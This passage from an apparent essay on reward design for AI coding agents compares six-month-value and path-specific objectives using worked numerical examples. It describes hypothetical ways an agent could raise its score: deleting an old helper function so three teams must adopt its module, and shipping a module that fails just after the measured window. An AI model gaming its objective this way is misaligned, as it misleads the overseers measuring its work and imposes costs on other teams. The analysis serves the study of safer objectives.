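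Six-month value also leaves out the 12 points the project loses over the year by being stuck with the good but tangled module instead of having the clean one, because it is calculated as if the project had replaced both on time. A reward based on the project's real value would include this loss, so the clean module would score higher. If the company can measure that value, it has little reason to hold the replacement date fixed. A path-specific objective is more useful when the company can measure only what each module delivers while in use.

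Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the system from changing people's preferences at all. In most of their examples, the only acceptable strategy is then to do nothing. For code, the equivalent rule would allow a module only if the project would replace it at the same time as it would have replaced the reference. This would exclude the tangled module, but it would also exclude the module that yields 13 points a month and should be kept.

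### Paths the fixed date leaves open

Even with the date held fixed, an agent can raise its score by getting other teams to adopt its code. Suppose the agent deletes an old helper function, forcing three teams to use its clean module instead. The company counts each team's use as 1 point of value a month, although none of them is better off. The module's six-month value rises from 60 to 78. If each new team also adds 4 points of removal cost, the score based on the project's value still rises, from 132 to 138.

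The company could treat adoption as delicate too, and count only the teams that would have adopted the reference module. Then the agent would gain nothing by forcing teams to switch, but it would also get no credit for a module that three teams chose because it was good. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar choice when they left loyalty out of the delicate variables. They call choosing these variables a complicated ethical decision, and it can't be made by mathematics alone.

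A fixed date can also hide failures that happen after it. Suppose a module yields 11 points a month until month 6 and then only 5, because it can't handle the new year's tax rules. If removing it takes 60 points, the project will keep it, since switching would gain only 6 × (14 − 5) = 54. The project then gets 66 + 30 = 96 points for the year, far less than the clean module's 132. But the failing module has the higher six-month value, 66 to 60, because that score is calculated as if the project had replaced the module before it began to fail. Deducting the points for removal reverses the order, with 90 for the failing module and 132 for the clean one.
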